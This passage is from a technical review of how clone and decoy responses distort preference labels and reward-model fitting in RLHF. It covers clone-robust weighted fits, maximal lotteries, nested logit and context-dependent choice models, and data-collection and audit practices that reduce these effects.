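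One result went the other way. When Claude Haiku 5.5 compared two sizes of the same model and an outsider, the larger sibling gained votes at the outsider's expense, as a target does when a decoy is added. This was one of eight combinations of judge and sibling type, and its interval barely excluded no effect, so it could be chance.

The order of two answers can affect a verdict far more than adding a third answer does. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested judges from four families of open-weight models and found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the answers swapped places. A judge that chose at random would reverse about half the time, so position must have decided many of these verdicts. The models date from 2024, and newer judges may do better. Bakshi and colleagues showed their judges every slate in several orders, which reduces this problem but does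 not remove it.

Judges may also fail to recognise a decoy as inferior. When Zhao and colleagues added citations to the worse of two similar answers, GPT-5.5 chose that answer 50.5% of the time. With three answers to choose from, a decoy with citations might therefore take votes from its target rather than make the target look better.

### Training on the affected labels

Eickhoff also trained models to rank search results using labels from slates with decoys. Three workers labelled each of 4,500 topic-document pairs. Labels from the decoy slates matched expert judgements 71% of the time, compared with 79% for ordinary labels. Models trained on the decoy labels also produced worse rankings. On a standard measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1, the better of the two training methods scored 0.24 with decoy labels and 0.30 with ordinary labels on web pages, 0.22 and 0.24 on medical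 articles, and 0.26 and 0.32 on news.

The decoys may not have caused all of that loss. Workers in the ordinary condition judged one document at a time as relevant or not, while those in the decoy condition ranked three, and only the top document counted as relevant. A group that ranked three documents without a decoy would have separated the effect of the decoy from that of the format.

Nobody seems to have collected human labels with and without a decoy among the options and then trained a chatbot or reward model on each set. The Oppenheimer experiment did train reward models on choices affected by clones, but its annotators were simulated.

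Wu's tests with deliberately flipped labels give a rough idea of how much damage to expect. Wu had to flip about 16% of the labels at random to halve the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses for a model with 86 million parameters, and about 33% for one with two billion. Accuracy on test pairs fell little at first, dropping by less than one percentage point when 10% of the labels were flipped.

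When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps, most of the signal remained, but flipping the 30% with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. A decoy should mostly change close choices, where errors do more harm. However, it would change only some of those labels, while Wu flipped every label in the group. A decoy's errors would also tend to favour the kind of response it made look better, and flipping labels by score gap does not reproduce that bias.

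## Fitting methods that resist clones and slate effects

Developers can correct for clones when they fit the reward, without changing any labels, because the distortion comes from how the fit combines the labels. They can correct for a decoy only if they know it was on the slate, so most proposed methods deal with clones.

### Robustness to approximate clones

Procaccia and colleagues call a fitting method *robust to approximate clones* if adding a close enough copy of a response barely changes the scores. Take any pool of responses and any tolerance $\delta>0$. There must be a distance $\varepsilon>0$ such that, if a new response $x'$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of some response $x$ in the pool,

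$$|r'(x)-r'(x')|\le\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad|r'(z)-r(z)|\le\delta\ \text{ for every } z \text{ in the pool}$$

where $r$ is the reward fitted without $x'$ and $r'$ the reward fitted with it. The copy must get nearly the same score as the original, and no existing score may move much. This is stricter than Tideman's criterion for voting rules, which concerns only the winner.

The definition applies when the labels show the true preference rate for every pair. With fewer labels, a copy adds evidence about what people like, so the scores should reflect it.

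Developers can easily handle exact copies by merging the labels of identical responses before fitting, so that the duplication doesn't affect the standard fit. This step misses near-copies, and merging all responses above a similarity threshold creates the abrupt boundary that Tideman objected to.

### The weighted fit

Procaccia's team instead gives less weight to responses that have close neighbours. Each response is a point in embedding space, and the developers choose a region $S$ of that space, the reference space, to stand for all possible responses. The weight $w(y)$ is the share of $S$ that lies nearer to $y$ than to any other response in the pool, with ties split evenly. The weights add up to one. The fitted scores are those that minimise

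$$-\sum_{y,z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

This is the standard loss, except that each pair counts in proportion to the product of its two weights. If all the weights are equal, the fit is the same as the ordinary one except for the strength of the penalty.

This method ranks responses by a weighted average of their win rates in which unusual opponents count for more, whereas the standard fit uses the plain average. In the earlier example with *a*, *b* and *c*, suppose the three responses are equally far apart, so each has a third of the weight. When the clone *c′* is added, *c* and *c′* get a sixth each. The weighted win rates are 0.53 for *a*, 0.50 for *b* and 0.47 for *c*, both before and after. So *a* stays ahead of *b*, whereas under the standard fit it lost its lead when the clone was added.

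A small example shows what happens when the copy is only approximate. Let the reference space be a square with sides of length 1, and put responses at three of its corners. Then add a fourth response close to the corner $(1,1)$:

| Response | Weight with three responses | Weight with four |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

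The two neighbours total about 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 that $(1,1)$ had alone. The other two responses lose little, and would lose less if the copy were closer.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones as long as each annotator's valuation changes only gradually with distance. Their proof relates the old loss to the new one in three steps.

1. Keep the original pool, but give $x$ the combined weight that $x$ and $x'$ will have, and give every other response its new weight. If the copy is at distance $\varepsilon$, the weights change by at most a multiple of $\varepsilon$, so the loss hardly changes. The penalty keeps the loss steeply curved around its minimum, so the best scores can't move far either.
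2. Split $x$ into two responses with identical preference rates and divide the weight between them. Every weighted win rate stays the same, so the scores do not change at all.
3. Replace the borrowed preference rates of $x'$ with its true ones. Neighbouring responses have similar values, so these rates differ by at most a multiple of $\varepsilon$, and the scores again move only slightly.

By this argument, no score changes by more than a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Halving this bound requires a copy four times as close. The constant grows when the penalty is weak or some response already has a very small weight, so the guarantee is weakest for pools already full of near-copies.

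### What the weights measure

In the Paris study, the researchers estimated the weights by drawing 100,000 random vectors from the reference space and counting how often each description was the nearest. The stable scores described earlier came from the unit cube as the reference space. The researchers also tried a narrower space, in which each coordinate had to be within a factor of two of the same coordinate in one of the descriptions. With that space, Romance scored highest on both datasets.

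The result is encouraging, but the unit cube is a strange choice. The embeddings had 1,500 dimensions after processing. OpenAI scales its embeddings to length one, so no two descriptions were more than two units apart, but a random point in the cube is typically more than ten units away from all of them. The nearest description then depends largely on which descriptions happen to point towards the cube. Procaccia's team acknowledges that the cube may include many points that correspond to no reasonable answer.

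Halpern and colleagues describe the guarantee as relative to a fixed geometry. Developers no longer have to detect duplicates, but they have to specify when two responses count as close. If the embedding places the full and thin museum responses close together, the method will treat them as redundant.

The weighted fit does not reliably protect against inferior copies. In the earlier example, 60% of people preferred the café response to both museum responses, and everyone preferred the full museum response to the thin one. Suppose the café response has half the weight and each museum response has a quarter. The weighted win rates are then 0.55 for the café response and 0.575 for the full museum response, which still ranks first because it always beats the thin one. The café response ranks first only if the thin one has less than a fifth of the total weight. The theorem excludes this case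 by assuming that close responses have nearly equal value.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, object that the reference space for these weights is arbitrary and that nearly identical responses can get very different weights. In the square, the newcomer at $(0.9,1)$ has 16 times the weight of its neighbour at $(1,1)$. If the newcomer moved to $(0.99,1)$, the neighbour's weight would fall to 0.0025, but if it landed exactly on $(1,1)$, the two would have about 0.19 each. With plentiful labels and responses of equal value, this hardly affects the scores, because they depend on the combined weight. It matters more when someone is trying to manipulate the data, since a well-placed near-copy can take nearly all the weight from the original.

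Berriaud and Wattenhofer's method uses only points within a chosen distance of some item in the set. They also show that no method can satisfy every reasonable demand. Suppose one item is far from two others that are close together. The distant item gets half the weight and the others get a quarter each. If one of the close pair gains an even closer copy, and each tight group keeps its total, the weights in the cluster become 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. But if the three items form a tiny equilateral triangle, they should get 1/6 each. The two arrangements can be arbitrarily close to each other, so a tiny movement would change the weights abruptly. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore require only that adding a copy barely change the weights of items beyond a certain distance from it. They designed their method for weighting benchmark tasks and did not test it on rewards.

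A unique response is also not necessarily a good one. If a pool contains nine ordinary descriptions of Paris and one page of garbled text, the garbled text may get a large share of the weight because nothing else is near it. Nearly every response beats it, so comparisons with it do little to distinguish the others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a similar problem with very weak anchors in their benchmark study.

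The theory also assumes many comparisons for every pair, but each description in the Paris study appeared in only one comparison. Uneven weights also make the fit noisier. If 100 of 1,000 labels carried 90% of the weight, the fit would be about as noisy as one using 120 equally weighted labels. Procaccia's team suggests grouping responses that share features and treating each group as one alternative, which would give more comparisons per alternative. Some groups might still be near-copies of each other, and the team leaves the choice of grouping method to future work.

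The weighted fit has another drawback when one network scores every response. The product of two small weights is tiny, so comparisons between near-copies count for very little, even though they teach the network that the thin museum response is worse than the full one. Hollender and Kraiczy study unanimous preferences that a fitted reward gets wrong. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward respects every unanimous preference if the differences between compared responses point equally in all directions and all have the same length. This condition would remove the disadvantage of close pairs, whereas the weighted fit reduces their influence. Even under these conditions, the reward can contradict a consistent majority ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy cite the weighted fit as related work but prove nothing themselves about adding clones.

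### The case for counting common responses more

Some researchers want common responses to have more influence. During training, the reward model mostly scores what the current policy writes, so errors about common responses do more damage than errors about rare ones. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes how a reward model fitted to older responses becomes inaccurate as the policy changes and proposes adapting it to the policy's latest responses as training proceeds.

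*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this by importance weighting, a standard statistical correction. A labelled response counts for more if the current policy is more likely to produce it than the original model was, and for less if the policy is less likely to. Refitting the reward model after every policy update would be ideal but impractical, so the method refits it in stages, with many updates in between. The paper's analysis shows that without such a correction, RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels.

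The two kinds of weighting can differ greatly. If a policy gives museum responses 80% of the time and café responses 20%, importance weighting keeps that ratio, while uniqueness weights might give each kind half. With enough labels, both lead to the same scores if a single Bradley–Terry model explains everyone's choices. When annotators disagree, scores from importance weighting measure how often people would prefer a response to what the model writes now, while scores from uniqueness weights measure how often they would prefer it to a response drawn evenly from the reference space. No user will ever see that even mix of responses, but it stays the same from one round of training to the next.

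A standard that follows the policy can keep changing. Suppose the policy mostly writes *c* in the earlier example. Response *b* does best against *c*, so training shifts the policy towards *b*. Once *b* is common, *a* does best, and once *a* is common, *c* does, so the policy could keep cycling through the three responses.

### Maximal lotteries

Where preferences form a cycle, no single response is safe from being outvoted, but a suitable mix of responses is. To find it, take the margin for each pair, which is the share of people who prefer the first response minus the share who prefer the second:

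$$M(y,z)=P(y\succ z)-P(z\succ y)$$

In the example, *a* beats *b* by 64% to 36%, a margin of 0.28. All the margins together make up this matrix:

| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 0.28 | –0.10 |
| *b* | –0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| *c* | 0.10 | –0.28 | 0 |

A *maximal lottery* is a probability distribution $p$ over the responses that no response beats on average, so that

$$\sum_y p(y)\,M(y,z)\ge 0\quad\text{for every response } z$$

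When three responses form a cycle, the lottery draws each one with probability proportional to the margin between the other two. The weights are 0.28 for *a*, 0.10 for *b* and 0.28 for *c*, which give probabilities of about 42%, 15% and 42%. Against *a*, for instance, the lottery loses 0.15 × 0.28 = 0.042 when it draws *b* and gains 0.42 × 0.10 = 0.042 when it draws *c*, so it breaks even.

Adding an exact clone of *c* duplicates its row and column in the matrix. The lottery still gives 42% to *a* and 15% to *b*, and *c* and its clone can split the remaining 42% in any way. Unlike the Borda score, the lottery does not depend on how often a kind of response appears in the pool.

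When one response beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it. This also keeps the inferior copy from changing the result. The café response beats both museum responses 60 to 40, so it gets all the probability, no matter how often the full museum response beats the thin one.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) proves a more general result about inferior copies, for use in comparing models. A *robust lottery* is a distribution with the best worst-case margin over a set of margin matrices that might be the true one. A *weak clone* is a copy that does no better than the original against any opponent. If a pool contains weak clones, transferring their probability in a robust lottery to the original gives a robust lottery for the pool without them. A decoy is normally a weak clone of its target, so the result covers its effect on the fit. The result doesn't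 cover a decoy that changes how people choose between the other responses, because then the margins themselves change.

Halpern and colleagues note that approximate clones can still affect the lottery, however close the copy is. Suppose 50.1% of people prefer the museum response to the café response, which gives the museum response all the probability. If we then add a second café response with one better-chosen adjective, and 50.1% prefer it to each of the other two, the lottery moves entirely to the new response. Standard rewards would differ by only about 0.004, the score gap that corresponds to a 50.1% win rate. Delemazure used the same kind of near-tie in the earlier counterexample with 101 voters.

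The damage is smaller away from near-ties. In the *a*, *b*, *c* example, adding a close enough copy of *c* would leave the combined share of *c* and its copy near 42%. But if people slightly preferred the copy to *c*, and the two did equally well against *a* and *b*, the copy would take all of that share.

### Nash learning

*Nash learning from human feedback* trains a policy towards such a lottery. Write $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ for the chance that people prefer a response from policy $\pi$ to one from policy $\pi'$. The aim is the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

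$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

For one prompt with a finite list of responses and no KL term, the solution is a maximal lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) also draws this connection. A real model has too many possible responses to list, so developers approximate the solution by self-play. They compare the policy's responses with those of its current or earlier versions, and train it to produce more responses like the winners. According to Halpern's team, several recent training methods work this way.

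These methods need a preference model that predicts a win rate for each pair of responses, instead of a reward model that scores each response separately. A preference model can represent a cycle, so it doesn't have to fit one pair less accurately to fit another better. That tradeoff is what makes a Bradley–Terry fit depend on the pool. The preference model still learns from a limited number of labels and may predict badly for kinds of pairs that annotators rarely saw.

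Developers usually add a KL term here too. It prevents the sudden jump between near-tied responses, but it also keeps the trained policy close to the base model. If the base model mostly produces museum responses, the trained policy will produce more of them than the maximal lottery would.

Halpern and colleagues report bounds, proved by Gölz and colleagues, on how much average satisfaction each method can lose. Suppose every annotator values each response between 0 and 1, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in value multiplied by $\eta$, so that a larger $\eta$ means more consistent choices. For large $\eta$, the response ranked first by the standard fit can be worth as little as about $1/\eta$ of the best response. A maximal lottery is always worth at least about $2/\eta$ of the best, and no other method can guarantee more from one comparison per annotator.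 These worst-case bounds do not show how the methods compare on typical data.

Developers may also dislike the method's target, the maximal lottery. If 51% of people prefer museum responses and 49% prefer café responses, the lottery puts all its probability on museum responses. It divides probability among options only when majority preferences form a cycle or a tie.

### Ratings for whole models

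The same ideas help with leaderboards, where a developer might enter many versions of one model. Berriaud and Wattenhofer describe an earlier method that treats evaluation as a game between a player who picks a model and an opponent who picks a task. Each task's weight is the probability that the opponent picks it in equilibrium, when neither player can gain by changing strategy. Adding an exact copy of a model does not change the result.

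When a game has several equilibria, adding a clone can change which one the software selects and therefore change the ratings. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) rates a model by how much a player would gain or lose by always choosing that model instead of following the equilibrium. This avoids having to select an equilibrium, because the gains can be unique even when several equilibria share them. An exact copy has the same payoffs as the original, so it gets the same rating and leaves the other ratings unchanged.

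These ratings apply to a fixed list of models, so they cannot score a new response during training. Berriaud and Wattenhofer also object that guarantees for exact copies usually stop holding when the copies differ even slightly, as two versions of a model always do.

### Choice models that allow for similarity

All the methods so far work from preferences between pairs. When annotators pick one winner from a longer slate, the trouble starts with Luce's rule, which treats a second museum response as a completely new option. Economists studying transport met the same problem with buses and trains, and in the 1970s they developed the *nested logit* model to solve it. The model sorts similar options into groups, called nests. The chance of choosing response $y$ from nest $N$ is

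$$P(y\mid S)=\frac{V_N^{\,\tau}}{\sum_{N'}V_{N'}^{\,\tau}}\times\frac{e^{r(y)/\tau}}{V_N},\qquad V_N=\sum_{z\in N}e^{r(z)/\tau}$$

where the first factor is the chance of choosing the nest and the second is the chance of choosing $y$ within it. The number $\tau$, between 0 and 1, measures how independent the options in a nest are. At 1, the formula is Luce's rule. Near 0, two equal options in a nest attract no more choices than one would.

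Return to the slate with two museum responses and one café response, where 60% of annotators prefer museum responses. The shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. With the museum responses in one nest, the museum nest must get 1.5 times as many choices as the café response, so

$$2^{\tau}e^{r_m-r_c}=1.5,\qquad r_m-r_c=\ln 1.5-\tau\ln 2$$

| $\tau$ | Fitted lead of the museum responses |
|---|---|
| 1 (Luce's rule) | –0.29 |
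| 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 |
| close to 0 | 0.41 |

A pair of one museum response and one café response would give a score gap of 0.41. The fit ranks the museum responses first whenever $\tau$ is below about 0.58.

The model also treats two responses from different nests as Bradley–Terry does, but for two from the same nest it divides the score gap by $\tau$, so a small difference in value can produce a lopsided vote. Bakshi and colleagues found this pattern on Chatbot Arena, where votes between versions of one model looked as if the score gap were 37% larger than it was. In a nested logit, that corresponds to a $\tau$ of about 0.73, which would not be low enough to prevent the reversal in the table. However, their figure comes from pairs of whole models, and near-copies of a single response could well have a lower $\tau$.

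Dividing the gap in this way reduces the harm from an inferior copy. Everyone prefers the full museum response to the thin one, and a Bradley–Terry model can fit this only with a large score gap, which puts the full response 0.31 above the café response. A nested logit with $\tau$ at 0.1 fits the same votes with a smaller gap, and the café response stays ahead by about 0.16. These figures come from solving the model for that example with all pairs equally common, not from an experiment. The nested logit does not correct the distortion from exact clones in pairs, such as *c* and *c′*, because the comparisons that cause it are between different nests.

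Someone also has to define the nests, which requires judging how close responses are to each other, as the weighted fit does. In the basic model each response belongs to only one nest, so a response that covers both museums and cafés has no natural place.

A nested logit cannot represent an attraction effect either, since adding an option never raises another option's share. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, propose a model that can. In their context-dependent model, every option on the slate may raise or lower the appeal of every other one. We can write the score of $y$ on slate $S$ as

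$$r(y)+\sum_{z\in S,\,z\ne y}u(y,z)$$

where $u(y,z)$ is the effect of $z$ on $y$, and then apply the softmax formula to these scores.

Simonson's beer experiment shows how the extra terms work. The students' choices imply that the cheap beer scores 0.80 below the good one without a third beer, 0.25 below with the $2.20 decoy and 1.40 below with the $3.10 decoy. Luce's rule allows only one gap for all three slates. In the context-dependent model, the basic gap can stay at 0.80, with extra terms for the third beer that narrow it by 0.55 in one case and widen it by 0.60 in the other. A developer could then train on the basic scores without the decoy's influence.

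This requires the developer to have stored full slates that vary. If every slate is a pair, the developer cannot separate the value of a response from the effect of its one rival. The number of terms is also an obstacle, because 1,000 responses have almost a million ordered pairs, and most responses in a preference dataset appear only once or twice. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, reduce the number of terms by using features of the options. In their model, the importance of a feature such as length can depend on the average features of the slate, so what the model learns from one slate can apply to responses it has never seen. They found new context effects in widely used choice datasets, though such correlations can also arise when people with different tastes see different slates.

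None of the training recipes described earlier uses a nested logit or a context-dependent model for its reward. Tang and Feng did get their best results with a choice model that does not assume IIA. But their labels came from a single reward model, so they could not show whether dropping IIA helps when annotators disagree or when a decoy affects their choices.

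## Collecting preference data so that clones and decoys do less harm

Developers can prevent some of the harm before anyone labels a response by changing which responses enter the candidate pool and which ones annotators see together. The first change mostly addresses clones, and the second addresses decoys and vote splitting between similar responses. Researchers have tested how such measures affect cost or benchmark scores in many cases, but have seldom tested whether they make the learned reward less sensitive to clones or decoys.

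### Merging duplicates and balancing the pool

Developers can merge exact copies with almost no effort. This works best before they collect labels, because then a response with five copies is no more likely to come up for labeling than any other.

Clustering can identify near-copies by grouping responses whose embeddings are close together. *TaP* (2025) describes a pipeline in which 65 models answer each prompt, which makes 2,080 possible pairs. The pipeline sorts the responses into five clusters and keeps one from each, usually the response nearest the centre, which leaves ten pairs to label. This was done to save money, but it also gives each kind of answer the same weight, however many copies it has.

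In cluster-balanced sampling, the developer first picks a cluster, with equal chances for each, and then picks a response within it. To see how this affects average win rates, suppose a pool of ten descriptions of Paris has two about cafés, two about history and six about museums. 60% of annotators prefer cafés to history, 55% prefer cafés to museums, and 70% prefer history to museums. When two descriptions of the same kind are compared, each wins half the time.

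| Kind of response | Average win rate, responses drawn at random | Average win rate, clusters drawn equally |
|---|---|---|
| Cafés | 55% | 55% |
| History | 60% | 53% |
| Museums | 45% | 42% |

Balanced sampling moves the café responses, which beat both rivals head to head, from second place to first. The history responses led under random sampling because they do well against museum responses, which made up six in ten opponents. A Bradley–Terry reward fitted to these preferences places history 0.21 above cafés with random sampling and 0.07 below them with balanced sampling.

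Discarding pairs from the same cluster saves labels, but only giving each cluster an equal chance of being drawn changes the fitted scores. If a developer draws pairs at random and discards those that pair two museum responses, museum responses are still the most common opponents. In this example, the fitted scores would stay the same. Two equal responses each win half the time, as equal scores predict, so the discarded pairs never affected the fit.

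Like the weighted fit, balancing gives more influence to rare responses, including bad ones. *DIVE* (2025), a method for training a model repeatedly on its own answers, therefore removes responses with extreme embeddings before picking a varied subset. A filter like this might also remove a response that some annotators would have chosen, such as the only one that draws on religious faith.

### How close is close enough

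Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026), in *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, measured similarity between options inside a small model that picks one option from a list, such as the likely purpose of a message to a bank. Paraphrases of the same option had an average cosine similarity of 0.984, but options with different meanings averaged 0.796. A threshold of 0.75 would have merged a typical pair of different options.

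Subtracting the average embedding of a fixed set of options that contained no paraphrases widened the gap, with average similarity then 0.931 for paraphrases and 0.463 for different options. Subtracting the average of only the options on the current list made paraphrases harder to detect. On a list of nine where six options meant the same thing, those six dominated the average, and their similarity to one another fell to 0.193. An average taken from a pool full of near-copies could hide them in the same way. These figures come from short option descriptions in one model, so developers need to set their own threshold using pairs of responses that people have checked.

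Even a carefully chosen threshold can delete differences that matter. Suppose one copy of the museum response correctly says that the Louvre closes on Tuesdays, while another says Mondays. Because only one word differs, their embeddings would be almost identical. If the developer merges them by keeping one at random, they will keep the wrong one half the time. Even when they keep the correct one, they lose the comparison that would have taught the reward model to penalise the mistake.

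A language model can read both texts and notice the changed day, but this takes one call for each doubtful pair. It may also miss subtler differences. When Zhao and colleagues gave judges strict instructions, for example, the judges declared ties even though one answer was missing steps in its evidence. Splitting the task in two largely solved this. One call reduced each answer to a record of its conclusion, evidence and omissions, with the citations removed, and another call compared the records. The judges then picked the fuller answer in 96.5% to 100% of cases. This test was of judging, not clustering, but an equivalence check could work the same way.

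It makes sense to use two thresholds, a strict one for merging responses and a looser one for deciding which pairs to sample and which responses may share a slate. Under the looser threshold, the two Louvre responses belong to one cluster, but both stay in the pool. Sampling a small quota of pairs from within clusters lets the model still learn about the closing day. The quota should stay small because easy wins over an inferior copy can lift a response above one that most people prefer.

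### Asking for different responses

Balancing can't help if the pool lacks a kind of response. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by asking one model to write all four responses at once, representing diverse values. The share of sets with a response that leaned towards traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with one that leaned towards survival values rose from 30% to 53%.

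They also tested what models could learn from such sets. A GPT-4o judge labelled responses according to a chosen set of values, and they fine-tuned Llama models on the labels. With ordinary samples, whether from one model or from 21, the trained models expressed those values better than the original model only about half the time. With deliberately varied samples, they did so about 70% to 90% of the time. This shows that varied responses made the preferences learnable, but the same judge supplied the labels and scored the results, so the test doesn't show whether people would like the trained models. It also didn't measure sensitivity to clones.

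Meta used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of about 233,000 choices by 3,603 people in five countries. For the opening prompt of each conversation, annotators chose one of four responses. Three came from the request for variety, and the fourth was a Llama model's default response. The default response may bring back some vote splitting. Default responses lean towards secular values, so people who wanted a secular answer may often have had two to choose between, while people who wanted a religious answer had at most one. Researchers could check for this vote splitting using the dataset's 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each.

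### Choosing which pairs to label

Thirty responses to a prompt make 435 pairs, and developers usually pay to have only one or a few labeled. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for choosing one pair per prompt. Thirty models answered the UltraFeedback prompts, and a language model supplied the labels. The researchers then trained a chat model and a reward model on each resulting dataset. The table shows some of the rules, with gains over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1.

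| Rule for choosing the pair | Responses to label per prompt | Chat model's gain (four benchmarks) | Reward model's gain (RewardBench 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Best of four against another of the four | 4 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| Best of thirty against worst | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| A large model against a tiny one from the same family | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
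| The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

The last rule uses a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty and improves as labels come in. Pairs with a wide gap produced the best chat models, and 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs improved chat models more than 60,000 random pairs did. Reward models were less sensitive to how pairs were chosen. They did fairly well with random pairs but badly with pairs from the same two models, and Melikidze and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than contrast for reward models.

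None of these rules checks whether the two responses are alike, and the researchers leave diversity constraints to future work. Selecting pairs with wide gaps filters out near-ties, which mostly waste labels, but it keeps pairs in which a good response easily beats a flawed copy of itself. Any resulting distortion is unlikely to have shown up in the benchmark scores, because a single model supplied all the labels and clones do most of their damage when annotators disagree.

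Some other methods do take similarity into account. Because many of the responses a model samples are near-duplicates, *AMPO* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2025) clusters them, takes the lowest-scoring response from each cluster, and trains the model to prefer the single best response to all of these. A bad kind of answer then counts roughly once, however many versions of it there are. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method outperformed SimPO, a relative of DPO, on the AlpacaEval benchmark. The response scores came from a fixed reward model, so this experiment also leaves out disagreement.

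*Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) uses a procedure that was designed to study personal taste but might also reduce both clone and decoy effects. The procedure takes 20 responses with nearly equal scores from a general reward model, sorts them into four clusters and keeps one from each. GPT-4 then finds the favourite through pairwise comparisons, as in a knockout tournament. Clustering removes most near-copies, and nearly equal scores make an obvious decoy less likely.

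*Diverse, not Short* (2025) describes DivPO, which pairs the most unusual of the high-scoring responses with the least unusual of the low-scoring ones. This pushes the model towards variety, but the labels no longer measure preference alone. If most of the pool is about museums, museum responses will tend to appear as losers even if annotators like them as much as the others.

### Designing the slate

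Showing annotators only two responses at a time avoids the vote splitting that Xu and colleagues found with slates of four, and leaves no third response on the screen to act as a decoy. But it requires more reading. An annotator who ranks four responses provides six comparisons after reading four texts, while judging six separate pairs means reading twelve.

Memories of one pair may still affect the next. A developer can prevent this by giving each annotator only one pair per prompt, but that makes disagreement harder to study. According to Halpern and colleagues, a developer with one comparison per annotator can't tell an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views. Under mild assumptions, two comparisons from the same person can reveal the mix of annotator types. One compromise is to give some annotators a second pair for the same prompt much later in the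 session.

If the developer uses longer slates, annotators should rank every response or at least name the best and the worst, because recording only the winner can lead to the reversal described earlier. Each slate should contain at most one response from each loose cluster, which keeps near-copies from splitting the vote and usually separates a decoy from its target. Within that limit, the developer should draw the responses and their positions at random, so that the top slot's advantage is spread evenly and no response always benefits or suffers from the same neighbour. These precautions take little effort, but their effect on decoys in real annotation is unmeasured.

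Preference data can be highly reliable even when the slate distorts it. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected people's preferences about how advertisements appear in chatbot responses, with the order of each pair randomised and a tie button available. The researchers repeatedly split the labels into random halves, and the preferences in the two halves matched closely (reliability of about 0.97), so random error had little effect on the overall preferences. But if a study showed the same decoy on every slate, both halves would contain the same distortion and match just as well.

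### Letting annotators report a tie

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that human preference datasets rarely let annotators say they are indifferent, because indifference seems to carry no useful information. The guidelines in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) allow that answer but tell annotators to use it "very, very rarely", for responses that are indistinguishable or equally poor. Annotators who follow that advice will have to pick a preferred response in most pairs of near-copies, and a small bias can decide which one they pick.

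A scale with a middle point records more than a choice between two responses. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) let annotators call one response much better, slightly better or about the same as the other. Ten of them judged 75 pairs again after three days. They preferred the same response 74% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 59% of the time if they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the difference could be chance. The researchers tested their models only on the strong preferences.

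*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports 17.9% higher agreement between annotators and 15.7% less annotation time with a more elaborate graded scale than with a forced choice. Only five annotators used each interface, so these differences could easily come from the annotators rather than the scale.

Developers can count each tie as half a win when they calculate a win rate, and they can also use the tied pairs for tie training. Some annotators may choose a tie to save effort. Developers can identify them by mixing in a few pairs with an obvious winner.

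### Recording what annotators saw

Many of these checks need information that preference datasets often lack. For each label, the developer should store every response on the slate, their positions, the instructions, the time taken, an anonymous code for the annotator, and any earlier pairs that person saw for the same prompt. Halpern and colleagues point out that the time taken can indicate how strong a preference is. The unlabelled responses in the pool are also worth keeping, with a record of the model and settings that produced them. Storage is cheap, but labels linked to individuals need some protection.

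Developers have to plan other checks before collection starts. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend repeating some items in later sessions and including equivalent items in different words. They suggest that repeating a small subset may be enough, since repeating everything would be expensive. In PRISM, where some items happened to repeat, one annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

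Deleting the least consistent annotators can change the majority verdict. It did so for 18.6% of prompts when Ghafouri and colleagues tried it on PluriHarms, a dataset of harmfulness ratings for prompts.

### A clone audit

A developer can adapt the Paris experiment by Procaccia and colleagues to check a real dataset. The developer adds copies of one kind of answer, fits the reward again and measures what changes.

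1. Choose prompts where many annotators have labelled the same responses and disagree, because clones do little harm when one set of scores explains all the labels. Sort the responses into kinds.
2. Write paraphrases of one kind, such as museum responses. Have annotators compare a sample of them with the originals, and set aside any paraphrase that clearly loses, since it is an inferior copy rather than a clone.
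3. Build two datasets of equal size. Add pairs that contain the paraphrases to one, and the same number of pairs with the original mix of responses to the other. Without the second dataset, the audit would confuse the effect of clones with the effect of extra data.
4. Fit the same reward model to both. Repeat this with fresh samples of labels as well as new random seeds, to see how much the scores vary by chance.
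5. Score a separate set of original responses with each reward, and compare the average gaps between kinds, because only the gaps affect predictions.
6. Calculate or train the policy that each reward leads to, and count how often it writes each kind of answer.
7. Repeat with other kinds of answer and with different numbers of paraphrases.

A change counts as a clone effect if it is clearly larger than the variation between repeated fits. The cheapest version copies existing labels onto the paraphrases, so the main expense is computing time. This assumes that annotators would treat a paraphrase exactly like the original. Collecting new labels avoids that assumption but costs more.

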